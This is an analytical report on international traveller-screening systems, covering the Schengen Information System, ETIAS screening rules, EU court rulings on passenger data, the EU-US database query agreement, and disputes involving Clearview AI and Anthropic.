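The UN could have some control without seeing any passenger data. In October 2025 the German government told the Bundestag that 83 patterns were in use, 53 of them for the federal police, 27 for customs and three for the federal criminal police. It listed how long each had been running, almost four years in one case, but did not reveal what any pattern looked for. The UN could require similar figures from every country that uses goTravel, along with the number of hits, the share that officers confirmed and the number of people refused boarding or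 arrested. A unit whose rules flagged thousands of people and led to no arrests would then have to explain why or falsify its figures.

When the five-year licence comes up for renewal, the UN could use this information by asking an independent auditor to examine a sample of the logs. It could refuse further updates to any government that did not allow the audit. That government's old copy might keep working, but with each quarterly release it would fall further behind on security and on the data formats that airlines use. This sanction is weaker than a remote shutdown, but the UN could apply it without holding a list of dissidents or reading anyone's travel records.

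## ETIAS and the European Union's common screening rules

A government that runs goTravel writes its own screening rules, and the UN never sees them. The European Union has a much stronger basis for common rules. Its legislature can define terrorism for all member states and decide which data a screening rule may use, and the EU Court of Justice can overrule a government that breaks those laws. If governments can share a screening system under one set of rules, they are most likely to do it in the EU.

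The EU's systems match travellers against databases and apply rules that officials fix in advance. They do not learn from data.

### A German alert at a Spanish airport

The Schengen Information System (SIS) is a database of alerts on people and objects. Police and border officers use it across the Schengen area, whose 29 countries have largely abolished checks at the borders between them. A visitor admitted by one country can travel on to the others, so the 1990 convention that set up the database generally required every country to turn away anyone whom another had listed for refusal of entry.

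In February 1999 an Algerian named Farid, who lived in Dublin and was married to a Spanish citizen, flew from Algeria to Barcelona. Spanish officers refused him entry because Germany had issued an alert against him. Spain later denied him a visa because of the same alert. It also denied a visa to Bouchair, an Algerian who lived in London with his Spanish wife, because of an alert against him. Neither alert included a reason, according to the judgment in *Commission v Spain*, reproduced in Statewatch's *European Court of Justice rule against Spain on refusal of entry* (2006).

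Spain argued that it had only done what the convention required. Germany was responsible for the accuracy of its alerts, and no other state could change them. The Schengen states had also promised not to list people with EU free-movement rights unless EU law allowed it, so Spain thought it could reasonably treat an alert as evidence of a serious threat.

The Court disagreed in January 2006. As husbands of EU citizens, both men had a right to enter unless they posed a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat". The convention, by contrast, let a state list anyone convicted of an offence that carried at least a year in prison, without assessing whether the person was dangerous. The Court accepted that an alert was evidence of a reason to refuse entry, but held that Spain had to find out why the alert had been issued before refusing the men entry.

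Germany had listed one of the men only because he had been convicted of driving without a proper licence, according to JURIST's *EU court says states must verify potential threats before banning immigrants* (2006). German law allows up to a year in prison for driving without a licence, but Spain did not make it a crime until 2007, so Spain had kept him out for something that was not a crime under its own law.

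Spanish officers could have asked Germany for its reasons. Each Schengen country has a SIRENE bureau, which holds the information behind its alerts. Under the rules of the time, the bureau had to answer other countries' questions within 12 hours. According to a House of Lords report, the database could scarcely function without these bureaux, yet the 1990 convention did not mention them. The Court held that Germany's duty to cooperate required it to give Spain enough information to judge the threat. The United States has no such duty to a foreign officer who gets a hit from its watchlist.

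The ruling protected only people with free-movement rights, such as the spouses of EU citizens living in another member state. Member states could still turn away ordinary visitors because of an unexplained alert. The judgment came almost seven years after Farid's flight. The court ordered Spain to pay the Commission's legal costs but awarded the two men nothing.

States have some freedom to depart from each other's alerts. Law Pluralism's *A v Migrationsverket* (2021) summarises a case in which the Court held that a state may grant a family residence permit to someone already on its territory despite an alert refusing that person entry. The convention also let a state admit a listed person for humanitarian reasons, in the national interest or to meet an international obligation, but only to its own territory. This compromise lets one government make an exception without deciding for the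 other 28, although the territorial limit is hard to enforce where nobody checks passports at the internal borders.

### How ETIAS will check an application

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will move part of this screening to before the journey. Visa-exempt visitors from almost 60 countries will need its authorisation to enter any of 30 European countries. They will apply online and pay €20, according to *Pre-travel Screening of Visa-exempt Visitors for Security and Migration Risks*, a page by eu-LISA, the agency building the system.

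As of the latest report, ETIAS had no launch date. In March 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced that EU ministers had set the launch for the last quarter of 2026. *ETIAS*, by the immigration consultancy Newland Chase, noted that the official website later dropped that target without giving a new one. In August 2026 Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay, and in mid-October Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported that a launch in 2026 was unlikely. How ETIAS will work is therefore known only from its rules, most of which are in Regulation 2018/1240 (EU, 2018).

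An applicant will give passport and contact details, education, type of job and the country where they plan to stay first. They will also answer questions about criminal convictions and travel to conflict zones. The software then makes three kinds of comparison:

- It checks the data against EU databases, including the SIS, police data held by Europol, and records of past overstays and refusals. It also checks Interpol's databases of stolen passports and of travel documents linked to notices.
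- It looks for the applicant on a dedicated ETIAS watchlist of people suspected of terrorism or other serious crime, or thought likely to commit it. Member states and Europol add the names.
- It applies screening rules, which compare the application with indicators of a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk.

The software must run the Interpol search without revealing anything to the country that requested the notice. This protects people whose own governments are pursuing them. A dissident's government, for example, should not learn from the search that the dissident has applied to visit Italy.

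If the software finds no match, it issues the authorisation automatically, usually within minutes. If it finds one, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of the EU border agency Frontex, check that the matched data belong to the applicant. They send confirmed matches to a national unit, which decides on the application.

If a member state supplied the data behind a hit, the application normally goes to that state's national unit, whose officials know the reasons for the hit. Germany would assess a traveller it had listed, even if they only wanted to visit Barcelona. This avoids the problem in *Commission v Spain*, where the officers making the decision did not know the reasons. If no state supplied the data, as with a hit from a screening rule, the application goes to the national unit of the country where the traveller plans to stay first.

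The national unit must generally refuse an applicant who is under an SIS alert refusing entry. But if the applicant is a family member of an EU citizen with free-movement rights, the unit must check the decision behind the alert and disregard the alert if that decision concerned only illegal immigration. This rule builds part of the 2006 ruling into the procedure.

When several states have supplied relevant data, the responsible unit consults the others among them. If any of these states gives a reasoned objection, the unit must refuse the authorisation, so the most cautious state decides for all of them. A government that disagrees can still issue an authorisation valid only on its own territory, on much the same grounds as under the 1990 convention.

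The ETIAS regulation gives states a common definition of terrorism, taken from a 2017 EU directive, whereas the Security Council gave the UN's members none. The regulation defines a security risk much more loosely. A threat to the public policy, internal security or foreign relations of a single member state is enough, and national authorities do not all interpret public policy in the same way.

### Who writes the screening rules

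A member state cannot write its own ETIAS screening rule. The EU legislature listed the personal details that a rule may combine: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. The European Commission defines the risks that the rules should address. The Central Unit at Frontex then turns these risks into indicators, such as a combination of nationality, age range and type of job, and must evaluate and revise them.

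The Central Unit must first consult the Screening Board, which has a representative from each national unit, one from Frontex and one from Europol. The board also advises on how to use the watchlist. Its members know which patterns their officers see, but most members work for the authorities that will act on the hits.

The Fundamental Rights Guidance Board is more independent. Its five members are Frontex's rights officer and one representative each from Frontex's consultative forum, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and the EU's two data protection bodies. The board assesses how application processing and the screening rules affect privacy and equal treatment, and publishes a report every year. Neither board can veto an indicator, so the Central Unit could keep one even if the rights board objected.

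The regulation forbids indicators based solely on sex or age, and any based on information revealing race, ethnic or social origin, religion, political opinion or several other traits. But it allows indicators based on nationality and city of residence, which can act as proxies for ethnicity or religion, and on education and job type, which can act as proxies for social origin.

Another difficulty is that the Commission can base the rules on statistics showing that a group has an unusually high rate of overstays or refusals. If officials have refused one group too readily, its high refusal rate can justify a rule that sends more of its members to manual review, where officials may refuse more of them. The new figures would then appear to confirm the rule. This feedback can occur without machine learning if people read the statistics without asking how other officials produced them.

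Before adding an entry to the ETIAS watchlist, a member state or Europol can use a tool that estimates how much the entry would increase the share of applications needing manual processing. An entry consisting of a common surname would produce a large estimated increase. The tool does not measure harm to travellers, but an agency that learns an entry would cause thousands of extra reviews has a reason to look for a more precise identifier.

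### Refusal, appeal and compensation

The national unit cannot refuse an applicant whom a screening rule has flagged until an official has assessed the individual; refusal is never automatic. If the unit still has doubts but lacks sufficient grounds for refusal, it can grant the authorisation and mark the file so that border officers look more closely.

A refused applicant learns the grounds and can appeal in the state that made the decision, under that state's law. This gives foreign travellers a clear right that many other countries' systems lack. But two applicants flagged by the same rule may face different deadlines, costs and chances of success because they named different countries as their first stop. An applicant who has never been to Germany may also have to appeal there because a German record produced the hit.

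A traveller harmed by unlawful processing can claim compensation from the member state that caused the harm, under that state's law, or from the responsible EU agency, under EU law. A state or agency is not liable if it proves that it was not responsible for what caused the harm.

This works well if the fault is easy to locate. Suppose a Frontex official writes a badly designed indicator, it flags a nurse from Brazil, and a Portuguese official refuses the nurse's application after a careless review. Portugal made the decision, so the nurse can appeal the refusal there. The nurse would have to bring any claim over the indicator itself against Frontex in the EU courts, and would need to learn enough about the indicator to show that it was at fault.

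### The limits set in *Ligue des droits humains*

The EU Court of Justice's most detailed ruling on passenger screening concerns PNR, the booking data that airlines send to governments. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU's 2016 PNR directive. The Belgian Constitutional Court then asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive itself was compatible with fundamental rights.

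In June 2022, in Case C-817/19, the Court upheld the directive but read it so narrowly that many national systems no longer complied.

| Subject | What the directive appeared to allow | What the Court required |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fighting terrorism and listed serious crimes | The same, but the serious crimes must have at least an indirect link to air travel |
| Flights within the EU | Collecting data on all of them | All flights only during a genuine terrorist threat; otherwise selected routes, travel patterns or airports |
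| Matching | Any database relevant to these crimes | Only databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert |
| Retention | Five years for every passenger | Six months, then only with objective evidence of a link to these crimes |
| Later searches of stored data | Outside approval to reveal masked data after six months | Prior approval by a court or independent body, except in urgent cases |

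The Court also barred states from using the data for purposes outside the directive. The Belgian law had allowed such use by opening the data to the intelligence services for general monitoring. This limit is much stricter than the Security Council's 2019 resolution, which encouraged states to use passenger data against organised crime in general.

The directive lets national units check passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this word rules out self-learning systems that could change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It was also concerned that such systems might be too opaque for anyone to establish why they had flagged a passenger, which would make it hard for the passenger to challenge the result in court.

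The judgment leaves unclear whether a state could train a model on past cases, freeze it and have officials approve each new version. Such a model would not change its own criteria, so it might satisfy the first part of the Court's reasoning. But if nobody could explain its scores, the objection about opacity would still apply. It is legally safer for an analyst to use machine learning to find a pattern and then write it down as a readable rule. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for some border systems.

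Criteria must also be specific and proportionate, and aimed at people whom officials could reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism or serious crime. Officials must consider circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt, and review the criteria regularly. The Court also banned indirect discrimination, so a rule that never mentions a protected characteristic, such as religion, can still be unlawful if it puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage.

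An officer must then review every hit individually. The Court noted that at least five in six people flagged by automated processing in 2018 and 2019 were found on review to have been wrongly identified. It treated this as a reason to insist on the review, rather than as proof that the system does not work, because an error that an officer catches in time should not lead to a search or an arrest.

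The share of flagged people who had done something wrong may have been lower than one in six, because a hit that survives review is not proof of guilt. German officers dismissed a smaller share of cases in 2024, but many of those cases concerned objects, so the two rates measure somewhat different things. Neither rate accounts for dangerous passengers whom the software missed.

The review works only if officers can disagree with the software. The Court told states to give officers clear and objective criteria, make them keep records and ensure consistent decisions. If officers find no reasonable grounds for suspicion, the unit must not pass the case on to other authorities. Those authorities should give more weight to the officer's conclusion than to the automated result.

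Affected passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. They need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure. If they sue, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and evidence, and the passengers must be able to as well unless state security is at risk. A judge can therefore review the criteria without making them public.

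The ruling interpreted the PNR directive, so it does not automatically govern ETIAS. But the Court based much of its reasoning on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to ETIAS. A traveller challenging an ETIAS indicator would probably rely on the ruling, especially the part about neutral rules that disadvantage a protected group.

### How member states have responded

Most member states have been slow to comply, according to the Statewatch research on retention. In October 2023 Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled parts of the law that led to the case. In December 2022 an administrative court in Wiesbaden found that the German police had processed passengers' data unlawfully. Germany has since deleted most records after six months, according to its 2024 figures.

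The delay is partly due to the type of law involved. A directive sets goals, and each member state writes its own statute to meet them. When the Court reinterprets the directive, about 26 national statutes still contain the old rules, and officials tend to follow their national statute until their legislature or a court changes it. Passengers can sue, but few know how long a government has kept their booking data. The Commission can take a government to court, as it did with Spain, but that case took almost five years from the Commission's first letter to the judgment.

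ETIAS should be less exposed to this problem because it is governed by an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state. No parliament has to copy the regulation's list of permitted indicators into national law, and a Court ruling against an indicator would remove it from the shared central system.

### How uniform the rules are in practice

The effect of common rules still depends on what each state enters in the databases. Under the 1990 convention, the state entering an SIS alert decided whether the case was important enough to justify one. In the early 2000s, Germany and Italy together entered well over half of all alerts refusing people entry, much more than their share of the Schengen area's population. Countries differed in how readily they listed people who had broken immigration rules, and the other states had to enforce those alerts, so the high numbers do not necessarily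 mean that Germany and Italy received more dangerous visitors.

A newer SIS law, in force since March 2023, requires an individual assessment before a state lists someone as a threat and makes states enter an alert when they issue certain entry bans. This should reduce the differences between states, but the law keeps the test of an offence carrying at least a year in prison, so national sentencing law still affects who can be listed. ETIAS will use these alerts, and central software cannot correct for a state that lists too many people or too few.

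The Entry/Exit System (EES) is a more recent test. It replaces passport stamps with a digital record of when non-EU visitors on short stays enter and leave, linked to their fingerprints and a facial photograph. The system officially became fully operational on 10 April 2026. Queues grew at some airports, and states could partially suspend the checks during a grace period. According to Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update*, states could stamp passports during a suspension and upload the passport data later.

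In February a Commission spokesman described these suspensions as flexibility already in the law, and said that no further extension of the phased launch had been announced (The Portugal News, 2026). The 150-day grace period ended on 6 September (Corry, 2026, *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time to implement the Entry-Exit*). Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal and Switzerland had jointly asked in a letter to keep the power to suspend checks after that date (Biometric Update, *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains*).

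Officials in Brussels had insisted there would be no extension, but then informally allowed nine Schengen countries to delay full biometric checks under the Entry/Exit System (EES) indefinitely, Liang (2026) reported in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*. The nine told Brussels that they would not enforce the fingerprint and face checks until the technology worked properly, according to *Biometrija na mejah EU do nadaljnjega zamrznjena!*, an article in the Slovenian magazine *Monitor*. Ryanair wanted the Commission to extend the exemptions formally until April 2027.

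The exception may be smaller than it sounds. According to the Russian radio station Говорит Москва, summarizing a report in *The Guardian*, the nine countries did not want a delay at every airport, and problems remained at 12 airports out of about 1,500 border crossing points. But twelve busy airports can still handle a large share of visitors. The Commission cites nearly 44,000 refused entries as evidence that the EES works, although that total does not show how many of those people the old passport checks would have caught.

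How the exception came about matters most for a shared system. The law set a limit on suspensions, nine governments found it impractical, and officials agreed informally not to insist on it. They may have been right to put shorter queues ahead of full compliance. But a traveller cannot easily tell from the published law which checks apply at a given airport, and governments have learned that they can negotiate over a common rule after it takes effect.

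Uneven checks can also produce false records. If someone enters through an airport that uses the EES and leaves through one that does not, the system could record an overstay. Officers could then refuse the person entry on a later visit because of that record, as Biometric Update's *EU decides not to suspend the EES even as it admits difficulties* explains. An airport could avoid this error by recording the passport even when it skips the fingerprints, or by uploading every departure afterwards.

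Such errors could also affect ETIAS, because it will search the EES for past overstays and its screening rules can draw on EES statistics. Suppose 1% of visitors from each of two countries overstay, but another 2% of visitors from the second country leave on time through an airport that fails to record them. The database would show overstay rates of 1% for the first country and 3% for the second. An official could then write an indicator for the second nationality that looked objective but was based on missing records.

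ETIAS depends on a fully working EES, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*. The delay to ETIAS's launch gives the EU time to deal with missing departure records. Before the Central Unit uses overstay rates to write a rule, it could check which airports failed to record departures and exclude visitors who might have left through them from the calculation.

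## The EU–US agreement on querying each other's databases

The EU can impose common screening rules on its own member states, but it has to negotiate with the United States. Since 2022 the US government has required every country in its Visa Waiver Program to let American officials query that country's databases about travellers. The EU is trying to bring its member states' separate deals with the US under one agreement with minimum safeguards.

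The query is simple matching and needs no learned model. American officials might use risk scoring before a query, to choose whom to ask about, or afterwards, to decide what to do with the answer.

### What the United States wants

The Visa Waiver Program lets citizens of participating countries visit the United States without a visa for up to 90 days for tourism or business. All EU member states except Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania belong to it. In February 2022 the US government announced that each participant must also conclude an Enhanced Border Security Partnership with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to a note by the Council of the EU, DHS expects the partnerships to be working by 31 December 2026 and will then assess each country's compliance. Missing the deadline would therefore put a country's place in the programme at risk, though it would not end visa-free travel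 immediately.

In 2009, the United States similarly made membership in its Visa Waiver Program depend on agreements that let police compare fingerprints and DNA in criminal investigations. The new partnerships go further by allowing checks outside criminal investigations.

The American case for these queries is that a visa-free visitor never meets a consular officer, and a conviction for armed robbery in Lyon may appear only in French records. Visa-free entry is also a benefit that the United States may attach conditions to. The exchange is meant to let French officers query American records too.

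The exchange would also cover people who do not benefit from visa-free travel. A Moroccan who lives in Belgium needs a visa for the United States anyway, but American officials could query Belgian databases about her so that Belgians can keep travelling without a visa.

### From the mandate to the September proposal

In June 2024, member states' ambassadors invited the European Commission to propose a common framework. The Commission issued its *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2025) in July 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU institutions on privacy, supported a common structure in principle, according to TechInformed's *EU-US visa waiver talks put biometric database access before Brussels*. The supervisor also pointed out that the EU had never before agreed to share personal data on a large scale for another country's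 border control, and that the Commission had supplied no impact assessment. The Council authorised negotiations on 16 December 2025 (Riehle, 2026, *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes*).

A framework agreement between the EU and the United States sets the conditions for exchanging data but does not authorise any transfer. Each member state then signs a bilateral agreement that names the databases American officials may query. Some states already have partnerships with DHS, which they and the United States would have to make consistent with the framework. Denmark would stay outside the framework, and Ireland would join only if the EU notified the United States, so the framework would at first cover 22 of the 24 member states in the Visa Waiver Program.

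Lead negotiators reached an agreement in principle in spring 2026. Their text, the Council of the EU's *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America* (2026), is dated 16 April. Statewatch published a leaked copy on 1 May, and a revised draft followed in June. Governments still disagreed in July about automated queries, retention and sensitive data, according to Biometric Update's *EU divisions persist over US border biometric data framework*.

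On 10 September the Commission proposed that the Council sign and conclude the agreement. The Council must first decide whether to sign, and can then conclude the agreement only if the European Parliament consents (The Brussels Times, *EU proposes border security deal with US as visa waiver conditions loom*, 2026). No vote by either institution had been reported by early December.

Parliament may vote on the agreement after it has started operating. The April draft lets the two sides apply it provisionally from the day they sign. The September proposal, linked in Euractiv's *Données des voyageurs* (2026), also covers provisional application. Exchanges could then begin under any bilateral agreement that was ready. The September proposal keeps the two layers and draws on national databases, but its detailed articles may differ from those of April and June.

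### One query, step by step

Suppose a Dutch student flies to Boston. Two years earlier, police in Amsterdam arrested her at a protest that blocked a university building, and prosecutors dropped the case.

Under the April draft, an American border officer may query Dutch databases if there is "reason to believe" that a traveller's entry could pose a genuine risk to public security or public order. The reason could be a doubtful passport, an existing American record or a pattern that analysts associate with risk. American officials apply their own idea of risk when making this judgment. They must also search their own databases, and the traveller must have some link to the Netherlands, such as citizenship or an earlier stay. The bilateral agreement caps the number of people they can screen.

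In July 2026 Lund and Berthélémy analysed the April draft for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. They fear that American officials will use social media to pick out political opponents. Visa applicants already have to list their accounts, and DHS plans to require the same of visa-free travellers. Lund and Berthélémy note that the draft's ban on discriminatory queries mentions sex, ethnic origin and religion but not political opinion. They go too far in concluding that political views would become a permitted reason for a query, because the words "in particular" introduce the list and show that it is not exhaustive. Still, the negotiators included political opinions in the draft's list of sensitive data, so they could easily have added them to the ban.

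The officer's system then sends the student's name, date of birth or fingerprints to the Netherlands. Dutch software must answer in near real time. If it finds a match, it returns confirmation, identifying details and any available photograph. No one assesses risk at this stage, although there can be a match only if a Dutch authority has recorded her. American border officers would get more from this first reply than EU police forces get when they search each other's databases under the EU's own Prüm system, where the first reply shows only that there is a match.

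After a match, the Dutch authority must immediately assess whether its record relates to a risk to public security or public order. It considers factors such as convictions, terrorist threats and immigration violations, and sends the United States an "indication of risk". If the traveller is waiting at the border, the indication must also arrive in near real time.

The draft does not specify whose definition of risk the Dutch authority should use. Lund and Berthélémy think it might have to apply American criteria. It could also interpret the same words as Dutch law does and decide that a dropped arrest at a protest indicates no risk. The bilateral agreement has to settle this, because a state may send risk indications only if that agreement authorises them and specifies their contents. If the Netherlands agrees to report every arrest for a public order offence, the student's arrest will be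 reported to Boston even if no Dutch official considers her dangerous. The agreement's wording matters even more because officials cannot weigh an individual case in the few seconds allowed and will have to turn the definition into a fixed rule in advance.

If the American officer wants more information, a Dutch official must check that the request meets the conditions in the bilateral agreement. Dutch law governs which details the official may send, though the student's admission depends on American law. The draft guarantees no human review in the Netherlands before the official's check, and by then the officer in Boston has the indication of risk and may have acted on it.

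A state can refuse to answer a query if answering would conflict with its own law or harm its security. In the automated steps, it can refuse only if it has programmed the refusal beforehand.

### Where the two legal orders differ

| Subject | EU law | US law or practice | April draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Police need a separate legal basis to use border data | Border control and policing overlap more | Border screening, any criminal investigation, and some other uses |
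| Sensitive data | Strict limits on use | Negotiators oppose a categorical ban on transfers | Use allowed under "appropriate safeguards" |
| Retention | No longer than strictly necessary | DHS keeps some records for up to 75 years | Each side sets its own periods |
| Solely automated decisions | PNR and ETIAS rules require human review | No general ban | Allowed if domestic law authorises them, with a chance to obtain human intervention |
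| Remedies | Everyone must have access to a court | Foreigners have fewer rights than citizens | Each side chooses which remedies to offer |
| Oversight | Independent data protection authorities | Several bodies, many inside the executive | Each side uses its own bodies |
| Suspension | Data protection authorities can halt transfers | No comparable authority | Either side can suspend after consultation, with 20 days' notice |

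EU governments had asked that sensitive data be transferred only where strictly necessary in an individual case. The American negotiators say the agreement should not exclude such data altogether, because the information exchanged may reveal it indirectly, according to Statewatch's *Latest EU-US data exchange draft shows EU still submitting to US demands* (2026). They are right that a surname or photograph can suggest someone's ethnicity, and a complete ban might block the photographs needed to identify people. But the EU request was narrower than a complete ban, and the American argument does not show why it would be unworkable.

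EU governments initially wanted to prohibit decisions made by a program without human involvement. By February the draft contained no explicit ban, according to Biometric Update's *DHS wants more than biometrics in US-EU data sharing agreement*, and the April text permits such decisions where domestic law does. Travellers must be able to obtain human intervention, but Lund and Berthélémy object that people rarely know that a program has decided their case. This matters most for online applications, because travellers at an airport can at least talk to an officer, though the officer may simply accept the program's decision.

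A European who wants to see or correct an American record has few legal rights. The US Privacy Act protects US citizens and permanent residents. Congress extended some of its rights to EU citizens in the Judicial Redress Act, but only for data transferred for criminal law enforcement, which would exclude border screening. Lund and Berthélémy conclude that freedom of information law is the only legal route left, and that agencies can often withhold these records. Travellers can also use the DHS redress programme, though most foreigners cannot use its fuller procedure. To sue, a person must show a concrete injury, which is difficult without knowing that the exchange took place.

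The dispute over oversight sharpened on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court gave the president broad power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which the EU had treated as independent in an earlier data agreement. Lund and Berthélémy doubt that independent American oversight is still possible, but they overlook that the draft allows for supervision by legislative bodies such as GAO, the congressional audit office. This is only a partial exception, because GAO can investigate and recommend but cannot order DHS to delete a European's record.

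The draft is stricter about passing data to other countries. American officials would need the consent of the state that supplied the data, even if no officer had attached a caveat. In Maher Arar's case, the restriction depended on an officer remembering to attach one. But the draft rule restricts only transfers of data, not what officials do with the person the data describes.

### Opinion 1/15 and the Canadian precedent

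Since a 2015 case about Facebook, the EU Court of Justice has required a country that receives Europeans' data to provide "essentially equivalent" protection. The country may use different laws and institutions, but they must protect people about as well in practice as EU law does.

Two years later the Court applied the standard to an agreement on sending airline booking data to Canada. The European Parliament had asked for a ruling before deciding whether to consent. In Opinion 1/15, delivered in July 2017, the Court accepted that Canada could use such data to fight terrorism and serious crime, but held that the EU could not conclude the agreement as it stood. The agreement allowed transfers of sensitive data without sufficient justification and let Canada keep data on every passenger after they had left the country. The Court also found some provisions on further use "too vague and general",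 and required Canada to notify individual passengers when it used their data in certain ways.

The EU and Canada signed a new agreement in 2024 that still lets Canada screen passengers, but under much tighter rules. It prohibits the use of sensitive data and lets Canada keep data on departed passengers only if there is objective evidence that they may pose a risk. A court or independent body must normally approve later uses of the data.

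The April draft with the United States would have trouble passing the same test. It sets no maximum retention period and does not require evidence of a continuing risk once a visitor has gone home. Europeans might learn about the exchanges only from a general notice. The Commission could reply that Canada receives data on every air passenger from the EU, whereas American officials would query only selected people. That difference might persuade the Court to accept the queries, but it is a weaker defence of long retention. The Dutch student's selection for a query would not justify DHS holding her details for decades after it had let her in and she had flown home.

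### Which criticisms still apply

Statewatch's *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws*, published in May, argued that the April draft broke EU law and exceeded the Commission's mandate. Lund and Berthélémy had called the exchange disproportionate because it covered minor threats. The June revision weakens this objection, one of the main ones, by requiring a "serious and genuine" risk. However, neither side defined public order, so officials could still disagree about whether a disruptive protest counts as such a risk.

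Two other changes are small. A state may send a photograph only if it is necessary for identification, and each side must review its retention periods every year, while the April draft required only "periodic" review. An annual review does not stop DHS from keeping a record for 75 years. The limit to national databases, which Statewatch also counts as an improvement, was already in the April draft.

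Statewatch found no other changes to the rules on protecting personal data, so the objections about automated decisions, remedies and oversight also applied to the June draft. Whether they apply to the September proposal depends on how far the negotiators rewrote those articles over the summer. The Commission maintains that its safeguards comply with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. According to Cuomo (2026), the Commission aims to make travel easier and, above all, to protect personal data.

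### What bargaining power does to a common floor

The best argument for the Commission's approach is that without it, each government would have to negotiate with DHS alone, with a deadline approaching and its citizens' holidays and business trips at stake. EDRi holds that no agreement is better than one that trades away fundamental rights, but rejecting the framework would not end the partnerships that some member states already have. Caribbean governments had less to bargain with, and the published accounts of their July memorandum with DHS include no retention period or procedure for correcting records.

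However, a weak framework could also remove protection. Under the April draft, transfers that follow its rules count as complying with data protection law and need no further authorisation. This would make it harder for a national privacy authority to block a badly drafted bilateral deal. The framework could therefore lower standards in countries that would have insisted on stronger protections, even if it raised them in countries that had conceded too much.

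The United States appears from the drafts to have had more bargaining power. The Council has not published its negotiating directives, so Lund and Berthélémy relied mainly on the draft in the European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2025). By their account, EU governments wanted a ban on solely automated decisions, limits on keeping data after departure, and an independent American body that would cooperate with European privacy authorities. The April text has none of these. The United States "strongly insists" on adding no further limits, according to notes in the June draft that Statewatch quotes.

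The European side won some protections. Each state chooses which databases to open, and an official must approve requests for detailed data. The exchange can stop if the United States suspends visa-free travel. This gives the United States a reason to maintain visa-free travel, but it does not protect a traveller whose data DHS misuses while that arrangement continues.

In theory, the EU could respond to US pressure over visas by requiring Americans to get visas. EU law provides for this when another country excludes some member states from visa-free travel, as the United States has long done. The European Parliament demanded it, the Commission declined, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to act. Because the EU has avoided this measure for years, American negotiators have little reason to fear it.

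The United States has conceded more when its companies depended on data transfers from Europe. After the EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for these commercial transfers, President Biden created a special court in 2022 to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Critics dispute the special court's independence, but its creation shows that a president can offer new redress without waiting for Congress. Border screening lacks that commercial pressure, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it.

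A ruling would strengthen the EU's position, because its negotiators could truthfully say they had no power to sign anything weaker. But Parliament waited about two and a half years for the Court's opinion on Canada, and the American deadline is the end of this month. If the Council applies the agreement provisionally, DHS could receive a lot of data before any judgment. Under the April draft, data already transferred would stay in the United States, under the same safeguards that the Court might have found inadequate, even if the EU later suspended the agreement.

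Member states can still protect themselves in the bilateral agreements by settling on a common definition of an indication of risk before any of them signs. For example, they could agree to report convictions for serious crimes but not dropped charges or arrests at protests. Otherwise DHS could get a broad definition from the government most anxious to keep visa-free travel and then press the others to match it.

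## Companies that supply one AI system to many governments

Governments that share data under a treaty can at least negotiate the treaty's safeguards. When a company sells one AI system to many governments, each customer makes its own terms, and the system may use data about people in countries that aren't customers. Two long disputes show how far national law can control such a supplier. Clearview AI, an American face search company, is fighting the British data protection regulator over photographs of people in Britain. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is fighting the Pentagon over limits on how the US government may use Claude.

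Both products depend on models trained on data, unlike most of the older screening systems. Clearview's model estimates whether two pictures show the same face. Claude is a general-purpose language model, so an official could use it to translate an interview or to rank passengers by risk.

### One collection of faces for every customer

Clearview's software gathers photographs from public websites and social media. A trained model converts each face into a series of numbers that are similar for two pictures of the same person. A police officer uploads a photograph, and the software returns the closest matches with links to the pages they came from. The company's customers include American police, immigration and border agencies, and Ukraine has used the service since 2022.

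Each government that runs goTravel chooses whom to put on its watchlist, but Clearview decides what goes into the single collection that all its customers search. That collection held more than 20 billion images in 2022. A country could order Clearview to leave its residents out, but a photograph on a website rarely shows where the person lives. When France ordered the company to delete its residents' data, Clearview's chief executive at the time replied that nobody could tell from a public photo whether someone was a French citizen.

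### The British case

In May 2022 Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined Clearview £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents and putting them in a database that any customer could search, according to its *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The ICO also ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had.

Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that Clearview served only law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors. *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, by 11KBW, the chambers of several barristers in the case, sets out the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal found that Clearview's activities were connected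 enough with people in Britain to fall within the law's territorial scope. But they fell outside its material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law regulates, because they supported the work of foreign governments.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt a private company from UK data protection law. Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* overstates the ruling. According to the ICO's *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling*, a 2023 statement that the regulator has since updated, the Upper Tribunal settled only jurisdiction and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law.

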